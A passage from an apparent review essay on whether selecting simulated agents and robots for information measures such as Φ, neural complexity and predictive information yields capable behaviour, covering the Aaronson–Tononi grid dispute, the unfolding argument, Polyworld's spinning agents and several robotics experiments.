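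Computer scientists had already learned that small circuits can be highly integrated. Leslie Valiant discovered networks called superconcentrators, which mix their inputs thoroughly with a number of connections proportional to the number of inputs. This refuted his own conjecture from the 1970s that such mixing requires a large circuit. According to Aaronson, people wrongly assume that global integration is too powerful for any simple process to achieve.

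### Tononi accepts the conscious grid

Tononi replied within about a week in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson published with a response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that the calculation did not use version 3.0 of the theory, but his argument did not depend on this. He accepted that a large expander made of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a simpler circuit, a flat square grid of XOR gates each connected to its neighbours, would be conscious.

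A square grid of n gates has √n gates along each side, so a cut down the middle severs about √n links in each direction, and the grid's Φ is roughly √n. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000, whereas a single line of a million gates would have only a few bits, like the ring. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) adopted the grid as a simpler counterexample than his own matrix.

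The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) points out that if every gate in the grid is at 0, they all stay at 0, and Φ is still proportional to √n. Effective information depends on what would happen if some of the gates had other values, so it can be high in a system that never changes. A measure calculated from recorded activity, such as Φ-atomic, would be 0 for the same grid because the grid's state never varies.

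Tononi accepted this strange result. He argued that a theory of consciousness has to explain established facts about the brain, and that "such empirical facts, and not intuitions, should be its primary test". The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, while removing the cortex abolishes it. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's wiring, which consists of modules with few connections between them. Tononi sees no reason to reject a theory that succeeds in the cases people can check just because its result for a grid is surprising.

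Tononi also tried to explain why a grid in particular might have experiences. A person looking at a blank wall sees an expanse in which every point is left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. In his view, something physical must specify all these relations, and a grid of connected elements has a matching set of causal relations whether its elements are on or off.

The theory's supporters don't expect a grid to be clever. Tononi and Koch take no position on the function of experience, and identify consciousness with a system's power to affect its own past and future states. *Of maps and grids*, a later paper from Tononi's laboratory, distinguishes experience from function even in a useful network, a grid-like one that turns an eye towards a stimulus. Standard tools of neuroscience fully explain how the network does this, but according to the paper they leave out how it feels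 to see the stimulus.

Aaronson replied that people have to check a definition of consciousness against clear cases, just as they would discard a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He also accused Tononi of a double standard. If nobody may assume that a grid is unconscious, then nobody may assume that the cerebellum is either, since it could have its own experience without the person being aware of it. The theory would then get no credit for predicting that the cerebellum is unconscious.

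Other commentators disagreed about the grid objection. Virgil Griffith had spent six and a half years on the theory as a doctoral student of Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch. Aaronson's *Integrated Information Theory* summarises letters in which Griffith agreed that high Φ could at most be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) considers the objection inconclusive, since some of the best theories in physics also make strange predictions. Pautz thinks integrated information theory may deserve acceptance despite the grids if it fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals.

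An experimenter who wants able animats does not need to settle that dispute, because neither side believes that raising Φ makes a grid better at a task. Tononi's reply may well save Φ as a measure of consciousness, but it does so by accepting that a system can have a very high Φ without any useful behaviour. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) rejects the theory, but similarly says the grid can exceed the brain's Φ without any complex information processing.

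### The same behaviour with no integration

Φ can also be absent where the behaviour is sophisticated. In a feed-forward network, signals travel from input to output and never return. Tononi and Koch explain why such a network has a Φ of 0 in version 3.0 of the theory. The outside world alone determines the input layer, and the output layer affects nothing else in the network, so neither can belong to an integrated whole. Once these layers are set aside, the same reasoning applies to the next ones in, until no layers remain. (Aaronson's simplified formula would give some feed-forward circuits a positive Φ, because it adds the two directions and so counts one-way influence.)

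A network with feedback loops can be replaced by one without them. The simplest method is to make a copy of all the units for every time step and connect each copy to the next, so that signals move forward instead of looping back. Over ten steps, the swapping pair becomes eleven rows of two units, where each row after the first swaps the values from the row before it. The last row contains the same values the pair would have after ten steps. The pair has a Φ of 2 bits, and the 22 units that replace it have a Φ of 0.

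In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) rely on the more general result that, with enough units, both feed-forward networks and recurrent networks, which have feedback, can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as desired. They cite programs that learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level, first with a feed-forward network and later with a recurrent one.

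Their target, like Aaronson's, was the theory of consciousness. The argument has four premises:

- The science of consciousness depends on physical measurements, which in the end rest on what people report about their experience.
- For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the other way round.
- No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
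- Internal workings cannot serve as the test of consciousness, because their connection with consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory tying consciousness to feedback is either false or untestable. It is false if it allows that the feed-forward twin may be conscious, and untestable if it implies that the twin is unconscious, because no experiment could then support it.

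Supporters of the theory dispute the conclusion but not the second premise. Tononi and Koch had already accepted that a feed-forward system that behaved just like a person would experience nothing, and concluded that no behavioural test is sufficient to establish consciousness. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, replied that this view implies that consciousness has no effect on anything, including the reports on which the theory is based. Only the second premise matters for selection. An animat with a high Φ and one with none could behave identically in every maze, and their fitness would then be the same.

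### Adding integration without changing the behaviour

Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ as high as desired without affecting what a network does. They split a feed-forward network in the middle and insert a circuit with a very high Φ, followed by a feed-forward network that reverses the circuit's effect on the signals. The second half of the original network then receives exactly what it would have received anyway, but the whole network now has the Φ of the inserted circuit.

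The inserted circuit has to be reversible. Aaronson's altered matrix would not work, because its duplicate rows discard half the information, which no later step can restore. The original Vandermonde matrix is reversible, but normalisation leaves its Φ, unlike that of the altered matrix, undecided between 2 log₂ p and n log₂ p.

If an experiment reports the Φ of the main complex, even the reversal is unnecessary. A large grid of XOR gates can sit beside a working feed-forward controller, with no wires between them. The grid is then the main complex, so the experimenter records its Φ, while the controller does all the steering. Selection for both Φ and performance could produce this arrangement as easily as it could produce a brain whose integration helps it steer.

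Φ also depends on the order in which a circuit carries out its operations. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, imagines a grid of input units that determine the values of a grid of output units. Normally all the outputs change at once. If the circuit instead updates one output at a time, keeping a record of which comes next, the outputs are the same after a full round, but hardly any information crosses between the halves of the system at each step. For a million outputs, Φ would fall from roughly 1,000 bits to a few dozen.

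Pruss considers measuring Φ over many steps at a time, which would restore the high value. He worries that this would make high Φ too easy to get. Small differences in today's weather affect almost all of the weather much later, so over a long enough interval the atmosphere would probably have a higher Φ than a human.

Aaronson reports that Tononi insists Φ is a property of physical gates and wires, not of the computation they carry out. On that view, the Φ values in the animat experiments describe brains that exist only in software, and the computer running them has its own Φ. Aaronson sees no reason why Φ should be the same whether a process is described as transistors, machine instructions or an algorithm. An experimenter who selects for Φ therefore has to choose a level of description, and a change that raises Φ at one level may leave it unchanged at another.

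### What limits on size can do

As far as ability is concerned, the best reply to the unfolding argument is that unfolded networks use many more units. Copying a 12-unit brain once for each of 1,000 steps takes about 12,000 units. The copy also loses any information older than its last layer, whereas a loop of two units can hold a bit indefinitely. Tononi and Koch give an example in which a small recurrent network has a Φ of 0.76 and its much larger feed-forward equivalent has a Φ of 0.

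Doerig and colleagues accept this point. Brains have to fit inside skulls and run on little energy, and feedback usually lets them do more with each neuron. For this reason, they expect waking brains to have high Φ, which would make Φ a good practical sign of consciousness in humans even if the theory is wrong. They mention image recognition as an exception, since feed-forward networks do it more efficiently. Several of the perfect block-catchers also had a Φ of 0 with a brain of only eight units, so a system with few units doesn't always need integration.

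Efficiency matters only while performance on the task counts towards fitness. A limit on the number of units would leave no room for both the idle grid and a separate controller. But if fitness depended only on Φ, selection would keep the grid and lose the controller.

Even with its size, wiring and Φ fixed, a brain can be good or useless at its task. If we swap Einstein's two motors, the unit that used to turn the animat left now turns it right. This changes neither the connections within the brain nor the Φ of any state it enters, but the animat now sets off in the wrong direction at each doorway.

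## A simulated ecosystem where neural complexity replaced survival as the goal

A hand-designed circuit shows what selection for an internal measure could reward, but evolution might never produce one like it. Yaeger bred agents for neural complexity in Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem where agents normally must find food and mates to reproduce.

### Life in Polyworld

Polyworld, which Yaeger introduced in 1994, is a flat plain with patches of food and a few barriers. At every time step, the program draws the scene from each agent's point of view and passes a row of coloured pixels to that agent's brain. The brain also receives the agent's energy level and a random signal. Its outputs control seven actions: moving, turning, eating, mating, fighting, changing the brightness of the front of the body, and adjusting the width of the field of view.

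Every action uses energy, and an attack by another agent drains more. Agents regain energy by eating, and die when they run out of it or reach a maximum age. Two agents reproduce if they are in the same place and both try to mate, and their offspring's genome is a mutated mixture of theirs. The genome sets how many groups of neurons the brain has, how large the groups are, how densely they connect and how fast the connections learn, but it does not list individual connections. Each connection starts at a random strength, which then changes with the activity of the two neurons it joins.

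Agents that stay alive and find mates leave more descendants, and the simulation does not score them. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, describes some behaviors that evolved in early versions. In a world with plentiful food and no edges, agents ran straight ahead, eating and mating constantly. In a world where parents gave up no energy to their offspring, agents hardly moved and ate one another.

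### Driven and passive runs

Yaeger's 2009 experiment used a simple world with 90 to 300 agents and a patch of food at each end. Each agent's brain could have up to 217 neurons, and each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. The first agents had nearly the smallest brains possible and a slight tendency to run towards green, the colour of food, and away from red, the colour of attacking agents. They did not reproduce fast enough to keep up their numbers, so the population would die out unless it evolved.

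In ten driven runs, natural selection acted as usual. Yaeger paired each with a passive run. Whenever an agent was born in the driven run, the program bred two randomly chosen agents in the passive run, and whenever an agent died in the driven run, the program killed a random agent in the passive run. The two populations therefore always had the same size and mutated at comparable rates, but in the passive run nothing an agent did affected how many descendants it left.

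The program recorded the activity of every neuron, and Yaeger calculated each agent's neural complexity after its death, leaving out the input neurons. According to Williams, the Polyworld studies divide the result of the formula by the number of neurons. A larger brain therefore does not automatically score higher.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster in the driven runs than in the passive runs, whose populations never faced selection. Complexity in the driven runs then levelled off, and the passive runs overtook them at about step 7,000. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, give a mean final complexity of 0.275 for the driven runs and 0.33 for the passive ones.

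The driven agents ended up behaving better than the passive ones. By about step 4,000, they had mostly moved into the food patches, in numbers that matched the amount of food in each. The passive agents never did. Williams repeated the experiment with ten new pairs of runs and measured how often agents ate and reproduced. For the passive runs, Williams counted the births that would have happened if mating had worked normally. Both rates rose in the driven runs and stayed flat or fell slightly in the passive runs.

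Yaeger and colleagues think complexity levelled off in the driven runs because the agents had found a good enough way of life. Most further changes to their brains would have been harmful, so natural selection removed them. Complexity rose again late in three of the ten runs, to about the passive level, apparently because a better strategy had spread.

When Joshi and colleagues switched off selection in their maze, Φ collapsed, but in Polyworld, complexity rose without selection. The studies used different measures, but their starting points probably also explain much of the difference. Joshi's animats had already evolved integrated brains, which random mutations broke up. The first brains in Polyworld were almost as simple as the genome allows, so random mutations mostly made them more elaborate. Complexity stopped rising once the genomes were scrambled, with about half of their bits on.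 The final value without selection is therefore roughly the complexity of a random Polyworld brain, and choosing agents for high complexity in order to find able ones would yield many random ones.

### Breeding for complexity

Yaeger then replaced natural selection with selection for neural complexity. The program kept a list of the most complex agents that had ever lived, usually 30, and whenever an agent died, it bred a replacement from two agents on the list. Skill at finding food or mates did not count towards a place on the list. To check the method, Yaeger also used it to breed for slowness, and the agents evolved to stay almost still.

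Neural complexity reached about 0.9, around three times the level in the other runs. After about 6,000 steps, with complexity at around 0.75, most of the agents were spinning in tight loops and ignoring food and one another. Near the peak their behaviour became more varied, although some still spun. They did not look for food, and they showed little sign of the interaction that mating requires. The first agents had tended to run towards food, so selection for complexity apparently did not preserve even that tendency.

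Turning in circles can help agents find food. Williams describes a world with small, evenly scattered pieces of food, where agents evolved to circle constantly and eat whatever appeared nearby. When the pieces were larger and rarer, agents circled until they saw one and then went to it. The agents bred for complexity also circled, but they didn't respond to food.

### How spinning raises the measure

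Neural complexity is high when neurons are active in varied but coordinated ways, and Yaeger's explanation is that spinning gives the brain this kind of input. Suppose two neurons each copy one of two neighbouring pixels, which can be light or dark.

- If the agent stares at a dark barrier, both neurons stay off. Their joint entropy is 0, and so is their complexity.
- If the two pixels flicker at random and independently, neither neuron helps to predict the other, and complexity is again 0.
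- If the agent spins, the view sweeps across food, barriers and other agents, so each pixel keeps changing. Neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same object, so they tend to change together. Let each be light half the time and let them agree nine times in ten. The joint entropy is then 1.47 bits, and each neuron has 0.47 bits of uncertainty given the other. Complexity is 1.47 − (0.47 + 0.47) = 0.53 bits.

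The pattern then spreads from the input neurons to the rest of the brain, where Yaeger measured complexity. A signal takes one time step to cross each connection, so neurons further from the input respond to slightly older views. During a smooth turn each view resembles the last, so the activity of these neurons stays correlated with that of neurons nearer the input. Much of the network can therefore become varied and coordinated even if the agent does nothing with the information except keep turning.

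An agent can therefore raise its complexity by changing what it looks at, without its brain getting any better at using what it sees. Yaeger and colleagues suspect this happened but did not test it. One test would be to measure the same brains in the dark.

Williams later measured complexity by giving every brain the same kind of input. After a run, Williams rebuilt each brain as it was when the agent died, fed it random noise for 1,000 steps and calculated complexity from its response. What the agent saw during its life could still affect the result, but only by having changed the strengths of the brain's connections. Among driven and passive agents, the results correlated well with complexity during life (0.85). The comparison did not include agents bred for complexity, so it is unclear how much of their 0.9 complexity would remain without the visual input from spinning.

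The noise test also deals with a second way to get a high value, dying young. Two unrelated coins tossed three times each will match on every toss one time in eight, and the activity of unrelated neurons can likewise look coordinated in a very short record. About 13% of the agents in Williams's runs lived for fewer time steps than they had neurons. Earlier studies excluded such agents, but Williams found that chance correlations could still inflate the values of short-lived agents.

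### How much rests on one run

Yaeger ran only a small number of simulations with complexity as the score, and the published curve comes from one of them. Yaeger and colleagues report that selecting purely for complexity "consistently" produced spinning, so it was probably not an accident of that run, though they do not say how many runs this covers. According to Williams, agents in longer runs began to explore more widely, but nobody has analysed those runs in much depth.

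Yaeger also described the agents' behaviour only in words, without reporting how often those bred for complexity ate or would have mated. They were clearly worse at living in Polyworld than the driven agents, but without these counts we cannot tell whether they were better or worse than the passive ones.

The result may also depend on how much there is to see and do in the environment. In an earlier experiment, a robot arm evolved for complexity learned to grasp a block. Yaeger attributes the difference from Polyworld to the arm's emptier surroundings, where the block was the only source of structured input. In Polyworld, food, barriers and dozens of moving agents provide varied input wherever an agent turns.

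### Would energy costs keep complexity down?

Neurons and connections normally use energy in Polyworld, but Yaeger removed this energy use from all the runs to simplify the analysis. Extra complexity therefore carried no penalty, as with the animats in the maze. Yaeger and colleagues have little doubt that complexity would fall if its energy use outweighed its benefits, much as animals living in dark caves have lost their eyes.

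Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, tested the effect of such a cost in a different simulation. Their agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid and had to eat food and avoid poison, using colour to tell them apart. In the simplest environment, the colours kept the same meaning throughout each trial. In the others, trials had two, three or four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. Evolution shaped the layout of the agents' neural networks over 400 generations, and each agent also learned from rewards during its life.

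An agent gained 1 point for each edible item and lost 1 for each poisonous one. It also lost 0.01 points at each of the 100 steps in a trial. In half of the experiments this penalty was fixed, and in the other half it grew in proportion to the size of the agent's network, measured as the number of connections plus non-input neurons. With the proportional penalty, an agent whose network doubled in size lost 1 more point per trial, the value of one edible item.

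With an energy penalty on network size, smaller networks evolved in all four environments. Leaving out the energy lost to the penalty, Heesom-Green and colleagues found no significant difference in how well agents fed themselves with and without it. Much of the extra size in the networks that evolved without the penalty was therefore surplus. The penalty also significantly reduced structural complexity in three environments, and the difference in the fourth narrowly missed significance.

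Unlike neural complexity, structural complexity depends only on a network's wiring. It compares how clearly the network divides into modules with how short the paths between its neurons are, and is highest when the two values are equal, even if both are low. To see where it came from, Heesom-Green and colleagues ran 20 more evolutions with fitness assigned at random. For a given network size, structural complexity mostly fell in the same range as in the agents selected for feeding. The researchers conclude that it was largely a by-product of size, though they think this may be because their networks had no feedback and so no memory.

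The penalty worked in this experiment because it was subtracted from the same score that food increased. In Yaeger's complexity run, energy was not part of the score. Yaeger had removed only the energy use of neurons and connections, so turning still used energy, and the agents spun anyway. If neurons had used energy too, the agents might have died sooner, but a complex agent would still have been added to the list of parents after its death.

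An experimenter could subtract a penalty for brain size from the complexity score. This would discourage large brains, but a small brain can also make an agent spin, and the score is already an average per neuron. A penalty for turning would address the spinning more directly, although selection might then favour some other way of getting varied input. Penalties seem better suited to reducing surplus complexity in agents that researchers also select for performance on a task.

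A penalty on network size can also make complexity harder to interpret. Without the penalty, the number of seasons did not significantly affect the networks that Heesom-Green and colleagues evolved. With it, four seasons produced smaller and structurally simpler networks than one or two. The agents found less food when the colours kept changing, so they had less to support a large network. The hardest environment therefore produced the simplest networks, although the hardest block-catching task had produced the most integrated ones.

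### Network features and adaptive behaviour

Selecting for complexity did not produce capable agents, so a more specific feature of the network might be a better target. Yaeger suggested identifying the structures that natural selection favours and using them to guide the evolution of artificial agents.

One candidate is small-world structure. A small-world network has tight clusters of neurons, with enough long-range connections that a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. In *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues analysed more than half a million networks from driven and passive runs. While the driven agents were adapting to their world, their networks became more clustered and their paths became shorter, both faster than in the passive runs. Later the passive networks overtook them on both measures, as they had on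 complexity.

Selecting for small-world structure would therefore have the same problem. Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues also cite earlier work that found this structure in networks evolved purely for complexity, so its presence does not show that a network evolved to do anything useful. *Identifying Neural Network Topologies That Foster Dynamical Complexity* reports that the most complex networks in Polyworld fall within limited ranges of structural measures such as clustering. Those ranges could help someone find complex networks, but not identify which of them are able.

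Williams and Yaeger (2017), in *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model*, studied how networks respond to a small disturbance, which dies away in an ordered network but grows in a chaotic one. Many researchers expect networks to process information best near the boundary between order and chaos, where they are stable enough to store information and flexible enough to pass it on. Natural selection moved the Polyworld brains towards this boundary while the agents were adapting, but the trend stopped well short of it once the population could sustain itself. Rewarding closeness to the boundary would have pushed the brains far beyond what the agents needed in their world.

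The best evidence that these features are related to ability comes from three worlds of increasing difficulty that Williams designed. In the easiest, small pieces of food grew everywhere. In the next, the pieces were larger but rarer, so agents had to see them and go to them. The hardest added poison, which agents had to recognise and avoid. The first two worlds supplied the same total food energy, and the third used the same food schedule as the second. Averaged over ten runs per world, neural complexity, small-world structure and closeness to the boundary with chaos all increased from each world to the next.

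These brains finished learning before birth, so the differences reflect what the agents had inherited rather than what they had seen. But as with the mazes and falling blocks, the agents had evolved under selection for behaviour. The comparison shows that harder worlds lead to more complex brains, but it doesn't show that having a more complex brain lets an agent cope with a harder world.

Williams compared whole populations because, in preliminary studies of individual agents, the relationships between neural properties and plausible measures of fitness were hard to interpret. Breeding for complexity requires comparing individuals, since it means choosing some over others in the same population.

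Natural selection also changed more than wiring. In Williams's repeat of Yaeger's experiment, eight of the ten genes that varied least across the driven populations had no effect on wiring. The least variable gene controlled physical strength, and the agents evolved to be weak because a strong body uses more energy in everything it does. The second least variable controlled how readily an agent tried to mate.

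## Robots that learned useful behaviour from an information measure alone

Selecting for an information measure has sometimes produced useful behaviour. In 2006, three years before Yaeger published the Polyworld experiment, Olaf Sporns and Max Lungarella evolved a simulated arm with vision and touch in a world that contained a randomly moving block. An arm's fitness depended on the amount of information structure in its sensory input, which is high when the readings vary a lot but are related to one another. The arms evolved to grasp the block, although they got no direct reward for touching it. Yaeger reports that arms evolved for maximum complexity grasped it as efficiently as arms evolved for grasping.

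### A block in an otherwise empty world

Apart from the block, the arm's world was either empty or full of random noise. As with the two pixels in the Polyworld example, neither an unchanging view nor noise gives any complexity. Only the block made neighbouring pixels change together, so the arm had to attend to it to raise complexity. Touching the block presumably raised complexity further, because the arm's touch readings then varied with its visual input.

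The measure still differs from the task. A perfectly steady grip would leave the touch sensors permanently on, and a constant reading has no entropy, so handling a block that keeps moving scores higher than holding one still. The difference evidently did not matter much in this world.

Experiments on physical robots support the link between attending to an object and information structure. Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, used a humanoid robot that turned its head to follow a red ball attached to its own arm. Sometimes they replaced the head commands with a recording from an earlier run, so the head made the same kinds of movement but no longer followed the ball. When the head followed the ball, complexity and mutual information were higher near the centre of the camera image, and entropy was lower. These effects were much weaker with the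 replayed movements.

The same robot also shows how such a measure could go wrong as a target. Lungarella and Sporns calculated transfer entropy, which is how much one signal helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what can be predicted from the second signal's own past. From the camera to the head motors, it peaked at 0.29 bits when the ball jumped to a new place every 5 time steps, and at 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. When the ball stayed still in the centre of the view, there was no significant transfer. Nobody selected this robot for transfer entropy, but a robot bred for it would gain more by jerking its own arm about than by keeping a steady eye on a ball at rest, which would gain it nothing.

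Coordinated movement doesn't always raise these measures either. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012), a review of animal and robot studies, describes an experiment in which coordinated behaviour without vergence (turning both eyes towards the same point) produced no more information structure than random behaviour.

### Robots chained together

*Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) used learning instead of evolution. The simulated robots had two wheels each and moved around an empty eight-by-eight-metre arena, either alone or joined by hinges into chains of three or five. Their only sensors measured how fast each wheel was actually turning. Each controller adjusted its own behaviour to increase the predictive information between one speed reading and the next, and the controllers could not communicate.

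A chain travels only if most of its robots push in the same direction, so Zahedi and colleagues used the middle robot's movement across the floor as an indirect sign of coordination. Chains learned to travel in long, continuous trails, and did this best when every wheel had its own controller. The chain of five robots with ten controllers explored fastest, followed by the chain of three robots with six.

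Predictive information rose during learning in every design, but the designs that explored fastest did not have the highest values. The table gives predictive information per robot in bits, calculated from recorded wheel speeds. The theoretical maximum is 9.81 bits.

| | One robot | Chain of three | Chain of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One controller for both wheels | 2.60 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| One controller per wheel | 4.01 | 2.25 | 2.39 |

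For a given number of robots, separate controllers gave both higher predictive information and faster exploration. This relation did not hold across different numbers of robots. A single robot with two controllers had by far the highest predictive information, but took much longer to cover the floor than the chains of three and five robots with separate controllers. As with the animats that had extra sensors, choosing among bodies by the measure would have eliminated those that performed better.

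The single robot's learned behaviour explains its high value. The controllers divided wheel speed into four ranges, fast and slow in each direction, so one wheel could reach at most 2 bits by the controller's own calculation, and it reached 1.80. While the robot drove straight, each wheel alternated between fast and slow. From the slow range, it sped up again 95% of the time and otherwise usually changed direction.

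All four ranges occur about equally often, which gives 2 bits of entropy, and the occasional reversal leaves about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the next reading. The difference is 1.85 bits, close to the observed value. A robot that held a constant speed and reversed just as rarely would have only about 0.8 bits. More than half of the measured value therefore comes from a shudder that does not move the robot across the floor.

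The rest does reward travel, because a wheel that seldom reverses is easy to predict. A robot that rocked on the spot by switching between one forward and one backward speed would score only 1 bit. The best way to score high while going nowhere would be to pass through all four speed ranges in a fixed cycle, which would give the full 2 bits. The robot cannot do this, because the wheel's inertia forces it to slow down before reversing, and a controller without memory cannot tell from a slow reading whether the wheel is speeding up or slowing down.

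Much of the coordination in the chains came from the hinges, so a chain kept going even though each controller was quite erratic. When a wheel in the chain of three was turning fast, its controller kept the same direction only about 60% of the time. But the chain could reverse only if at least two robots did, which required four wheels to switch together. Zahedi and colleagues put the probability of this at about 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. By the same reasoning, a chain of five needs three robots, and so six wheels, to switch together, which has a probability of about 0.4%.

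Whether long trails are useful depends on the robots' task. They suit exploration, though this arena contained nothing to find, but they would be a fault in a robot guarding a doorway. The experimenters also had coordination in mind when they set up the learning. They tried dividing the speeds into 3 to 30 ranges and chose four, having found less coordination with more than eight. According to *Higher coordination with less control*, a rise in predictive information alone does not show how behaviour has changed, because the change depends on the body.

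*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) describes a simulated ring-shaped robot with 18 joints, each controlled by a single neuron that maximised a short-term version of predictive information. The ring soon began to roll, and when it hit a wall it rolled back the other way. Other researchers had already evolved controllers that made the same robot roll in a chosen direction, but that took many generations and a fitness function designed for the task. Maximising predictive information produced rolling more quickly, but researchers could not use it to choose the direction.

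### Measures of movement

In 2008, Valerio Sperati, Vito Trianni and Stefano Nolfi evolved groups of robots by selecting for high mutual information between the robots' movements, leaving sensor readings out of the measure. The groups developed coordinated behaviour.

Robots score higher on this measure when their movements change in a coordinated way than when they move steadily together. Two robots that drive side by side at a constant speed share no information, because their movement never varies and there is nothing to predict. If both switch between forward and backward at the same moments, spending half the time on each, they share 1 bit. They also share 1 bit if one always goes forward when the other goes back. This would suit an engineer who wanted synchronised movement, but might not suit one who wanted the robots to carry a load across a room.

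Robots can also share information without responding to one another. Two identical robots with the same built-in rhythm, started together, would stay in step even if they were blind. Random disturbances would reveal this, because robots that could not sense each other would gradually drift apart. Starting them at different points in the rhythm would not, since a fixed delay is just as predictable.

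The closest thing to the experiment that nobody ran with the maze animats used a snake-like robot without legs, wheels or sensors. Researchers first evolved these "snakebots" for speed. *Measuring Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System* then reported that the fastest ones had well-coordinated actuators (the devices that move the joints), according to a measure based on excess entropy. Excess entropy is another name for predictive information over a system's whole past and future. Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006), in *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System*, then used a measure of this kind as the fitness function. The new snakebots moved in a regular pattern and coped well with difficult terrain.

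In this case, selecting for a measure that tracked performance still produced performance. But the researchers had checked the measure against the fastest snakebots before selecting for it, and they wanted it to approximate selection for speed. The task therefore still influenced evolution through the choice of measure, even though distance travelled no longer counted.

In 2008 Joseph Lizier and colleagues also evolved a snake-like modular robot, but they selected for information transfer between its modules. Pulses of information transfer began to travel along its body. The researchers compared these pulses to gliders, the small patterns that move across the grid in some cellular automata.

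A gait can have high excess entropy and no transfer entropy. Suppose every joint repeats a fixed rhythm and the snake crawls steadily forward. Excess entropy can be high because the past of the whole body predicts its future very well. But transfer entropy is 0, because each joint's own past already predicts its next position and a neighbouring joint's state doesn't improve the prediction. Transfer entropy rises only when a neighbour's state helps predict a joint's movement better than the joint's own past does alone. Such movement may help the snake adjust to uneven ground, or it may only send ripples along a body that stays in place. Selection for transfer entropy would treat the two alike, because the measure does not include distance.

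### Does an empty world explain the successes?

Yaeger attributes the difference between the arm and Polyworld to the arm having one source of structured input and a Polyworld agent having many. Most of the agent's actions also directly changed what it experienced. An agent could therefore have high complexity while behaving in many different ways, including spinning in circles.

On this account, useful behaviour depends on whether the world leaves only useful ways to raise the measure. An empty world can do this, but the wheeled robots show that emptiness is not enough. Unlike the arm's world, their arena contained nothing, and they could not have seen an object anyway. All the structure in their input came from their own wheels. They still found one useless way to raise predictive information, the shudder. They travelled because inertia and the lack of memory made rocking on the spot less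 rewarding.

The ring-shaped robot is a similar case. It had many possible movements, but a closed ring on flat ground tends to roll when its joints bend in a coordinated sequence. With a differently shaped body, the same coordination might have produced only wriggling.

Yaeger's explanation is harder to apply to the snakebots, because they had no sensors and so could not have raised the measure by seeking out structured input. They may have succeeded instead because friction with the ground turns many coordinated patterns of bending into movement, which would make most ways of raising the measure at least somewhat useful. It probably also helped that the researchers chose a measure on which fast snakebots were already known to score well.

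The groups evolved for mutual information are the weakest test of the explanation, because mutual information is close to a measure of coordination. Selecting for it could be expected to produce coordinated movement. The arm is better evidence, because the formula for complexity doesn't refer to hands or blocks.

One could test Yaeger's explanation by giving the arm a second source of structure, such as a striped wheel turning slowly within view of the camera. Its stripes would make neighbouring pixels vary together, as the block does, and the arm could watch it without moving. If Yaeger is right, some populations should evolve to stare at the wheel. Touch might still give the block an advantage, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with the touch sensors left out of the measure.

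In the successful cases, the designers had also built bodies suited to the behaviour that appeared, such as an arm for handling things or a ring for rolling. In *How Information and Embodiment Shape Intelligent Information Processing*, Polani, Sporns and Lungarella (2007) argue that any body favours certain flows of information before anyone sets it a task. In their example, a robot has a movement sensor on each leg. Each sensor mostly registers the movement of its own leg, so the robot has largely separate flows of information from the start. They propose developing a controller from these natural flows first and adding goals later.

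If that is right, selecting for information may bring out the behaviour that a body makes easy. Whether anyone wants that behaviour depends on who designed the body and why. A Polyworld agent's body makes turning easy, though nobody designed it for spinning.

### Sensors, motors and hidden units

The measures in these experiments were also calculated from different variables than Φ. Φ and Φ-atomic can depend entirely on hidden units, which have no direct link to the outside. The swapping pair, for example, has 2 bits of Φ-atomic in any world and any body. But a wheel's speed sensor can provide even 1 bit of predictive information only if the wheel turns at changing speeds, and the wheel's weight and the floor limit how its speed can change. *Informational Embodiment* (Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi, 2024) treats the whole body as a communication channel and describes how the information passing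 through it depends on the precision and placement of sensors, the accuracy of motors and the shape of the body.

Swapping the maze brain's two motors doesn't affect Φ for any given brain state, but it does change what the sensors detect next. A measure calculated from the sensors depends on what the animat does, so the swap would usually change it. The measure might not fall, though, since an animat that turns away from every door could still have a varied and predictable view.

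Measures over motors lie in between. A controller can send any sequence of commands, so a measure calculated from commands alone is almost as easy to raise as one calculated from hidden units. Using the actual position of a joint or speed of a wheel is safer, because it also depends on weight, friction and whatever the robot is pushing against. The hinges could affect predictive information in the chains because the sensors recorded the wheels' actual speeds, not the speeds the controllers had commanded.

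In Polyworld, computing the measure from sensors instead of hidden units would not have solved the problem. Yaeger notes that including the input neurons in the complexity calculation generally made little difference to the trends. Spinning also seems to raise complexity through what the agent sees, so a spinning agent would score well on the complexity of its visual input and probably on its predictive information.

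A designer who wants to select for such a measure therefore needs to choose variables that the world constrains and check that the easy ways of changing them are useful. This is possible in an arena with nothing but wheels and walls. In a world as varied as Polyworld, the designer would have to anticipate every movement that gives an agent an interesting view, and it would be simpler to score the agents on finding food.

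Early in evolution, a task score may not help distinguish between agents, because almost all of them may fail equally badly. Polani and colleagues suggest that information measures could direct evolution where the environment otherwise gives little short-term guidance. An experimenter can try this by adding predictive information to the task score.

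## Eight brain measures rewarded with the task and without it

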